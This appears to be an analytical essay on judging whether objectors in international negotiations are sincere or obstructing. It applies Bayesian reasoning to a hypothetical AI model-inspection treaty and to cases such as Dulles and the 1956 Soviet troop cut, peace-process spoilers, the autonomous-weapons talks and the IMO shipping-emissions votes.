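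The same figures give the value of the offer. With an 80 per cent probability of obstruction and no offer, the governments would have gone ahead, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. With an offer, they wait if the delegation accepts and go ahead if it refuses. They could then mistakenly wait for an obstructor that accepted (probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) or override a sincere party that refused (probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The expected loss is 0.16 × 4 + 0.04 × 6 = 0.88. The offer therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.32, and is worth making if the loss from making it is smaller than that.

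The threshold changes with the stakes. If a leak would let criminals copy a dangerous model, the harm from overriding the objection might be 16, and the governments should go ahead only above 80 per cent. If the objection concerns the length of a form, the harm might be 1, and they could go ahead above 20 per cent.

This calculation is too simple because it treats every sincere objection as sound and every obstructive one as unfounded. If only half of sincere objections are sound, the average loss from overriding one is 3 and the threshold falls to 43 per cent. If the leak is real, the governments should fix it whatever the delegation's motives, and apply the threshold only to the request for more time.

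### When every concession looks like a trick

Bayes' rule cannot help an analyst who has decided in advance that nothing the other side does will count in its favour. Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the best-known example. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, found that when Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to attribute this to weakness or failure, and his low opinion of Soviet character hardly changed. He therefore took a concession as a sign that Western pressure was working and a refusal as confirmation that the Soviet leaders were hostile.

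The American reaction to a Soviet troop cut is an example of this reasoning. In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 1.2 million in its armed forces. Its huge army was the threat that most worried Western planners. Bowen concludes that Khrushchev wanted to free money and workers for the economy and to reduce tension with the West, and that he pushed the cut through despite significant opposition from the military and the Soviet elite.

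American officials explained the cut in several other ways. President Eisenhower thought the Soviet Union was copying his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and keeping fewer soldiers. Dulles thought that it needed the men in factories and on farms, and that it wanted to weaken support for rearmament in West Germany. Intelligence analysts expected the smaller army to fight better on a nuclear battlefield.

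Some of the doubts were reasonable. Moscow had never published detailed figures for its forces, so nobody could tell how much of the cut was real, and it could recall trained soldiers quickly. Dulles had also suggested in November 1955, months before the announcement, that the Soviet Union might cut military spending even without a disarmament agreement because the burden was so great. If a hostile Soviet Union was as likely to cut its army as a friendly one, the ratio was 1, and Dulles was right to infer nothing about its intentions from the cut. Bowen thinks Dulles was wrong about the economy and that it did not force the cut.

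Dulles's mistake was to let no possible concession change his mind about Soviet intentions, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule. Before the delegation answers the offer, the analyst puts the chance of obstruction at 80 per cent. The delegation has a 32 per cent chance of accepting, which would lower the estimate to 50 per cent, and a 68 per cent chance of refusing, which would raise it to 94 per cent. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, always equals the starting estimate, in this case 80 per cent. So if a refusal would increase suspicion, an acceptance has to reduce it.

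Dulles was less rigid than this account may suggest. Scholars at a later conference on his career formed a complex and even contradictory picture of him, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly. Bowen notes that Dulles gradually came to see the Soviet Union as "less menacing". American officials also correctly judged five of the nine Soviet attempts at reassurance that Bowen studied, though they misjudged the other four, including the offer of May 1955. Bowen chose the cases to compare theories, so these numbers are not a general error rate.

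### How the same signal divides its audience

Dulles had unusually firm views, but ordinary people also interpret signals to fit what they already believe. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments to test how members of the American public with different outlooks responded to costly signals of reassurance. It focused on the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most readily, so the signals increased disagreement.

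Suppose a suspicious observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the delegation is obstructing, and a trusting one thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. The delegation then accepts the offer. If both observers think an obstructing delegation is a quarter as likely to accept as one with a genuine objection, their estimates fall to 50 and 6 per cent, and the gap between them narrows from 60 points to 44. If the suspicious observer dismisses the acceptance as a trick and stays at 80 per cent, while the trusting one still falls to 6, the concession widens the gap to 74 points.

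Analysts can reasonably use their existing beliefs to interpret evidence. If a government has signed and ignored three earlier agreements, an analyst can reasonably give its fourth signature little weight. But it is a mistake to use the same belief twice, first to set high starting odds of obstruction and then to dismiss evidence against it. The analyst can avoid this by asking what an obstructor would do and what a sincere party would do, without considering which kind of party the government is more likely to be.

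Kertzer and colleagues surveyed the public. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) instead compared how political leaders and intelligence agencies judged the intentions of rival states. Leaders often relied on vivid personal impressions and their own theories, while agencies concentrated on the military capabilities they were used to measuring. In the inspection talks, a minister might trust the delegation because of a frank conversation at dinner, and an intelligence agency might distrust it because the country is buying more chips. Neither observation is direct evidence of whether the delegation would accept a safer rule.

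### Looking for obstruction only in opponents

Analysts also go wrong by checking some parties for warning signs and not others. Suppose a list has ten independent warning signs, and a sincere party has a 20 per cent chance of showing each one. A sincere party then has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of showing at least one. An analyst who checks only a rival against the list is therefore likely to find something suspicious even if the rival is sincere, and will not see that an ally would probably look just as bad.

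The people who choose whose objections to scrutinize often have an interest in the result, and a government is less likely to question its own diplomats' objections than a rival's. The United States had good reasons for reducing its demand for inspections in 1987, but a Soviet analyst using a list of warning signs could have recorded that it backed away from its own proposal once the Soviet Union had accepted it.

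### Tests that obstructors learn to pass

A warning sign loses its value when obstructors find out about it. Suppose 60 per cent of obstructors and 30 per cent of other parties reply slowly, which gives a slow reply a likelihood ratio of 2. Once obstructors learn that slowness looks suspicious, they hire more staff, and only 10 per cent of them reply slowly. Honest delegations from small countries can't afford more staff, so the figure for other parties stays at 30 per cent. The ratio is now 1/3, and a slow reply has become evidence of good faith. An analyst who keeps using the old ratio will put the odds of obstruction six times too high, and will wrongly suspect mainly the poorest delegations.

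Most other signs in speech and conduct are just as easy to fake. Some tests are much harder to game because an obstructor can pass them only by giving up what it wanted. If it admits a trial inspection next month and signs a rule that binds it immediately, it loses the year without inspectors and gains nothing from being believed. A principled objector loses very little, since the guarded room has already solved its problem.

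Even these tests fail if the obstructor expects the rule never to take effect. The obstructor then loses almost nothing by accepting, so the ratio for acceptance is close to 1 and the estimate in the worked example stays near 80 per cent. Before giving an acceptance a ratio of 1/4, an analyst should work out what an obstructor would lose by accepting.

Bowen proposes another signal that is hard to fake. He argues that foreign governments believe a reassuring gesture when leaders risk their own political position to make it, usually by acting against the military or another powerful group at home. Leaders can often make the population suffer for a failed policy, but they cannot shift the loss of their own jobs onto anyone else. In the inspection talks, a minister would take this kind of risk by accepting inspectors despite public opposition from the country's largest AI developer.

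By Bowen's own account, the troop cut of 1956 gives this theory only limited support, because existing distrust explained more of the American reaction. It also shows that foreign observers may not see a quarrel inside another government, or may not believe it matters, and that a leader who takes political risks may lose power. Officials in Washington were discussing whether Khrushchev would soon be replaced, and his successor might have reversed the policy. Governments can also stage such quarrels. At the Bonn summit, Schmidt publicly appeared reluctant to accept a measure he wanted, so an analyst should look for opponents who have given something up to try to stop the leader, for example by resigning.

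The chair of a negotiation can safely announce the tests that are hard to game. For example, a sincere delegation that knows an early trial inspection would establish its good faith can offer one. But if the chair announced that replies were being timed, delegations would reply faster whether or not they were sincere, and the timing would no longer help tell them apart.

### Safeguards for the analyst

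An analyst who writes down predictions before the evidence arrives has less room to reinterpret it. Before the other governments send their offer, the analyst should record how likely a sincere party would be to accept it, how likely an obstructor would be, and what counts as acceptance. A request for a second guarded room could be a refusal or a minor detail, and the analyst can more easily decide which before knowing who made it.

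Predictions help only if somebody has to act when they fail. In May 1955, American intelligence analysts forecast that Soviet bloc forces would stay about the same size through 1960 and become more effective. The Soviet Union then announced two large cuts. The next estimate, in August 1956, still presented Soviet forces as increasingly capable, and the cuts did little to change the official view of Soviet intentions. The 1955 forecast would have been more useful had it stated what the analysts would conclude if Soviet forces shrank.

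A second team can argue the opposite case. Dulles himself initiated such an exercise, Project Solarium, which the Princeton Alumni Weekly describes as a full-scale evaluation of American foreign policy at the start of a new administration. In 1953 three teams each prepared the best case for a different strategy towards the Soviet Union. The exercise compared policies rather than testing each later Soviet move, and it evidently didn't stop Dulles from explaining away the troop cut three years later. A second team therefore needs to keep working throughout a negotiation.

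That team would write the most plausible innocent account of the delegation's conduct and estimate its own likelihood ratios from the same documents. If the first team thinks late hardening doubles the odds and the second thinks the release date explains it, they will report 50 and 33 per cent. Both figures are below the threshold, so the teams can leave the disagreement unresolved. If one figure were above it, they would know which fact to investigate next. People who really doubt the first team's view do this job better than people told to disagree by a manager, who may not try hard to make the case.

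The analyst should also complete the same checklist for every party that asks for a change to the rule, including allies and the analyst's own government. A colleague can remove the names from the records first, though an experienced reader will still recognise some of the countries. A long history of broken promises can justify higher starting odds for a rival, but it justifies a different ratio for the same conduct only if it also changes how likely that conduct is. If an ally and a rival have both rejected two drafts without giving a reason, the analyst has to be equally suspicious of both refusals or identify a difference between them.

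Finally, a report should give a range, because a single percentage looks more precise than the guesses behind it. In the worked example, suppose the ratio could be between 2 and 4 for the gain from delay, between 1 and 2 for late hardening, and between 1/8 and 1/2 for acceptance. The probability of obstruction could then be anywhere from 14 to 73 per cent. The threshold of 60 per cent lies inside that range, so a minister given only the middle figure will not learn that the decision could go either way.

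## Choosing a response when the motive stays uncertain

A minister who hears that the chance of obstruction is between 14 and 73 per cent still has to decide what to do. Officials who oversee peace agreements after civil wars face the same problem. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, first published in 1997) examined how they handled it. Stedman defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it.

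### Three kinds of spoiler

Stedman sorted spoilers mainly by their goals. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as safety for its followers or a share of power, though it may refuse to bargain over it. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. A greedy spoiler's goals grow when taking more is easy and shrink when it becomes difficult or risky.

Spoilers tend to justify themselves in one of three ways. They may say they are afraid and demand protection, say the deal is unfair and demand more benefits, or say their cause is just and demand recognition. Officials have to judge whether the claim is true, because a party that wants total power can also say it is afraid.

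The right response depends on the type of spoiler. Officials can give a limited spoiler what it wants, which Stedman calls inducement, if the other parties can accept that. Concessions alone make a greedy spoiler ask for more, so officials need to set rules for acceptable behaviour and reward or punish the spoiler accordingly, which he calls socialisation. A total spoiler will use any concession to grow stronger, so the others must either defeat it or go ahead without it, which Stedman compares to a train that leaves at a fixed time, whoever is on board.

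He tested these ideas on five cases.

| Case | Spoiler and type | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1993–94 | Hutu extremists (total) | Threat to withdraw peacekeepers | Genocide, with over 800,000 dead |
| Cambodia, 1991–93 | Khmer Rouge (total) | Election without it | It lost influence and later split |
| Cambodia, 1992–93 | The existing government (greedy) | Inducement | It lost the election, kept much of its power and attacked its partner in 1997 |
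| Angola, 1991–93 | UNITA rebels (greedy) | Inducement | Return to war, with about 300,000 dead |
| Mozambique, 1992–94 | RENAMO rebels (limited) | Inducement and socialisation | RENAMO accepted electoral defeat and entered parliament |

The misdiagnosis in Rwanda was the most disastrous. President Juvénal Habyarimana had signed an agreement to share power with a mostly Tutsi rebel force, but kept delaying the new government. American officials saw no split between him and the extremists and assumed his followers would accept whatever he did. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties carried out the agreement. On 6 April 1994 Habyarimana gave in, and that night attackers killed him on his way home. Stedman concludes that he was a limited spoiler who had stalled because he feared his own former followers. The threat worked on him, but it encouraged the extremists,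 who wanted the peacekeepers gone. In January an informant had warned the UN that the extremists planned to kill Belgian soldiers to drive the UN out.

In Cambodia, UN officials first examined the Khmer Rouge's demands, which were to expel all ethnic Vietnamese and dismantle the existing administration. Meeting these demands would have violated human rights and wrecked the peace, so the officials rejected both. They secured the support of China and Thailand and held the election on schedule, while leaving the Khmer Rouge free to rejoin. But this approach made the UN depend on the existing government, and its officials did little while the government's police attacked and killed opponents.

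Inducement worked in Mozambique partly because RENAMO had no other source of money. The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, had a $15 million fund to help RENAMO become a political party, and could release the money as RENAMO complied. RENAMO kept finding new grievances anyway. When it tried to boycott the election, Zimbabwe and South Africa had to warn it that they would not accept any obstruction.

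Stedman assigned the types himself, from evidence of what each party intended at the time. Experts had disagreed about how to classify nearly all of the parties. Some believed that the Khmer Rouge had a moderate wing, others that Habyarimana was an extremist, and many who knew Mozambique doubted that RENAMO's goals were limited. Stedman's advice is sound if officials know which type they face, but they often find out too late.

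The word "spoiler" also favours whoever designed the agreement. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, argue that a party that looks like a spoiler to the other side may have reasonable objections and may want to make an unfair process fairer. They add that imposed or badly designed processes encourage spoiling. Mediators desperate to avoid failure may also encourage it by offering concessions to whoever causes trouble.

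### What carries over to talks without violence

Stedman's basic advice applies to the delegation in the inspection example, even though it is not a spoiler in his sense because it uses no violence and has signed nothing it could undermine. The other governments should solve the problem a principled objector raises, set firm limits on how much they will concede to a hard bargainer, and stop waiting for a party that wants no rule.

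His findings about the people in charge may be more useful than his types. Mediators who had spent years on an agreement tended to assume that every party still wanted one. American officials who had long supported UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, found excuses for him when he went back to war. UN staff in Cambodia cared so much about holding an election that they overlooked how the government was conducting it. The chair of an AI conference could similarly want an agreed text so much that they see an empty one as a success.

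Going ahead without the objector is harder in AI talks than it was in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge grew weaker while other Cambodians formed a government. A country that stays out of an inspection treaty keeps its chips and engineers, and its developers may gain an advantage over competitors subject to inspection.

### Responses that do not depend on the motive

Since the diagnosis may be wrong, governments should look for a response that does limited harm either way. For example, they could start inspections now but keep the training records closed until the guarded room is ready. The harm might be 1.5 in either case, since a sincere delegation still runs a small risk and the inspectors learn less at first. With the earlier figures, waiting has an expected harm of 4*p* and going ahead 6(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of obstruction. The compromise does the least expected harm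 when *p* is between 37.5 and 75 per cent. Governments should wait if *p* is below that range and go ahead if it is above.

To reach such a compromise, the governments can fix the stated problem by a set date. If the engineers need four months to fit out the room, the governments might allow six. A sincere delegation then gets the problem fixed, and an obstructor delays inspections by six months at most. If the objector was right and the work runs late, inspectors will enter before the room is secure. The governments can limit that harm by applying the later date only to the training records.

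A deadline has little effect unless something happens when it arrives. When decisions require consensus, a delay that lasts until governments agree to end it can be prolonged indefinitely by one objector. If the delay instead ends unless governments agree to extend it, any one supporter of the rule can block an extension. A delegation that needs only six months should be willing to accept this second arrangement, perhaps with an extra month or two. But if the delegation was right about the leak and the engineers fail to fix it in time, a single government could force the rule into effect with the leak still open. An independent panel with the power to grant one extension would reduce that risk. Even an automatic date can be moved by those with the power to change it, as the EU did with the date for its high-risk AI duties.

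Governments can also put the burden of proof on the delegation that wants more time. Before each extension, it would have to report what it had tested, what remained to be done and how long that would take. This would harm an objector that is right but can't prove it because its evidence is secret or it has no laboratory. The other governments should pay for a poor country's tests and let a few trusted experts see the secret evidence.

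A reservation lets a state join a treaty but opt out of a particular clause. The delegation could accept inspections and opt out of the clause on training records. If its objection was right, the reservation protects its own country but leaves countries that did not notice the danger exposed. A delegation that was obstructing will try to opt out of the inspections themselves. Treaty law forbids reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose, but states often disagree about what that purpose is, so the negotiators should list the clauses from which a state may opt out. They could also make each reservation lapse after two years unless the state renews it and explains why.

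### Autonomous weapons: leaving a consensus forum

Under a consensus rule, the objector can block all of these responses too. Supporters then have to accept what the objector offers, start with those willing to join, or move to a forum that decides by vote. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have faced this choice for years in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

They began to use the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia among those against. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. Neither resolution created binding rules, and the talks in Geneva continued. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that governments also missed a treaty deadline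 set by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed at the November 2026 review conference. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account is detailed enough to show what each side gave up. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were ready to do it in one year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

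On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night its supporters dropped "framework", then accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. They at first presumed this instrument would be a protocol, but then gave that up too. At about two in the morning they were discussing a text that left the instrument's legal force to be decided later. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

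The night amounted to a series of unplanned acceptance tests. If Russia had objected only to a binding treaty, the two o'clock text should have resolved most of its concern. Its refusal suggests that it wanted no new restrictions at all. This fits its public position that existing law is enough, so its objection looks more like open opposition than a pretext. Delegates also heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. That may have been true on Monday, but Moscow had all week to send new instructions. The episode reveals less about the United States, which Løvold says helped to weaken the text. He attributes the last refusals to Russia, but the United States could also have opposed the final text and stayed quiet while Russia blocked it.

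The supporters made repeated concessions and got no commitment in return. They would have done better to decide in advance on the weakest text they would accept and to announce that they would pursue rules elsewhere if the conference fell short of it. They could have done this without anyone's consent. Instead, they face two more years of talks, after which Russia or the United States can still veto a binding protocol. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

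Supporters of weapons treaties have moved to another forum when negotiators could not reach consensus. When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write a separate treaty, and 122 signed it the next year. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

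States that adopt a treaty without the objectors put themselves at a disadvantage if the objections were right. Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines back. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same choice. If Russia is right that existing law is enough, they will have accepted extra limits for little benefit. Even if Russia is wrong, the states most likely to use the weapons will still be outside the treaty.

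The same applies to inspections of AI models. A willing group could begin inspections without the delegation and find out whether the guarded room works. But if the room did leak, the group's own developers would lose their secrets first, and a thief who copied a dangerous model could harm people in every country.

### Shipping: a majority votes for delay

Voting stops a single objector from blocking a rule, but a majority may also want delay. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, usually decides by consensus but can vote. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which combined a standard for cleaner fuel with a price on greenhouse gas emissions. Ships that missed their targets would have had to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would have gone into a fund to help clean up shipping, including in developing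 countries.

The United States walked out of those talks and called the proposed carbon pricing "blatantly unfair", according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. The others went ahead without it, voting 63 to 16 for the framework. Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025), which records the vote, reports that governments expected to adopt the framework formally in October so that it could take effect by March 2027.

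Before the IMO's October meeting, the United States threatened tariffs and port taxes in response to the Net-Zero Framework, which President Trump called a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". After a week of argument, governments voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). That article attributes the idea of adjourning to the IMO's staff, while Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia proposed the motion. Both may be right, since the staff could have suggested adjourning before Saudi Arabia proposed it.

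An analyst should be careful about inferring motives from the 57 votes. Some came from states that wanted to kill the framework, and others from governments that had not declared a position and may have feared American tariffs. Argus Media notes that some had supported the framework in April. The Maritime Executive suggests that supporters might see the postponement as a victory, because the framework would probably have lost a vote on adoption, and a defeat would have ended it.

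The voting rules favoured delay. Amending the treaty on pollution from ships takes a two-thirds majority, but postponing the decision took only a simple one. Even after adoption, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the amendment by objecting in writing. Liberia, which opposed the framework, has one of the largest ship registers. Anyone who wants to replace consensus with voting in AI talks should therefore check how many votes it takes to postpone a decision as well as to make one.

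IMO (2025) announced that the adjourned meeting would resume in 12 months while governments worked towards consensus, but governments did not agree to put the framework to a vote if they failed. In spring 2026, nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework, and the committee invited new amendments. It also set 4 December for the adjourned meeting, but only if the committee confirmed the date that week, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026).

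*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework survived a round of talks in September largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. But talks in late November ended without a text. Several delegations now argued that the treaty annex the framework would amend could not cover mandatory payments. On 30 November the IMO gave the ordinary committee the day reserved for the vote, according to *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026).

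The legal objection may be correct, but it relies on no new facts. The framework had been a draft amendment to that annex, with mandatory payments, since April 2025. Delegations that raised the point only 19 months later need to explain why they waited. If they want a solution, they can name another treaty or annex that would be suitable.

The committee ended its meeting on 4 December without adopting anything, but agreed to base further talks on an outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares this outline with the original framework. The framework had two levels of emissions target, while the outline starts with one, which would split into two at an unspecified time. The outline does not set the figures. It would also let companies that miss a target invest in cleaner shipping projects, and possibly earn a return,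 instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote by arguing that a divisive decision could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). That is a serious reason, because states that lose a vote still have to enforce the rule on their own ships. But supporters have conceded a lot for unity. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries backed the two-level target and the fund, the parts that the outline weakens.

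Some of the objections have merit. Governments worry about the price of the transition and whether ships will be able to get enough clean fuel. Biofuels made up only 1.2 per cent of reported marine fuel in 2025, though their share had more than doubled in a year. The negotiators are considering regular reviews that would adjust the targets to the supply of fuel. These reviews would let them adopt the rule now and soften it if the objectors turned out to be right. But until the first review, shipowners might have to pay for missing targets they had no practical way to meet.

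Delay is also less attractive to opponents when others can act without them. Gao notes that regional rules are still moving ahead. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a single global rule to replace regional carbon prices so that ships don't pay several times for the same emissions. A government that speaks for its shipowners therefore has a reason to settle. One that mainly wants to protect oil sales may prefer separate regional rules. The American tariff threats show that a powerful objector can also try to punish those who go ahead.

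The next talks will be a good test of whether the objectors accept a concession they asked for. According to Carbon Brief, a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the option to invest instead of paying into the fund. If those governments vote for a package that contains this option, they were bargaining for better terms. If they reject the package for a new reason, the other governments will have weakened their rule without winning any votes. Tonga has warned that the outline only delays the major fights until the next session.

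The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* reports that the committee meets for a day in April 2027 and again in October, and that the adjourned meeting could resume on 15 October if the committee then agrees. Supporters could make that date a deadline by saying now that they will ask for a vote on the best text available. If they lost, they would have no global rule, but they could work on regional ones instead of waiting for another session.
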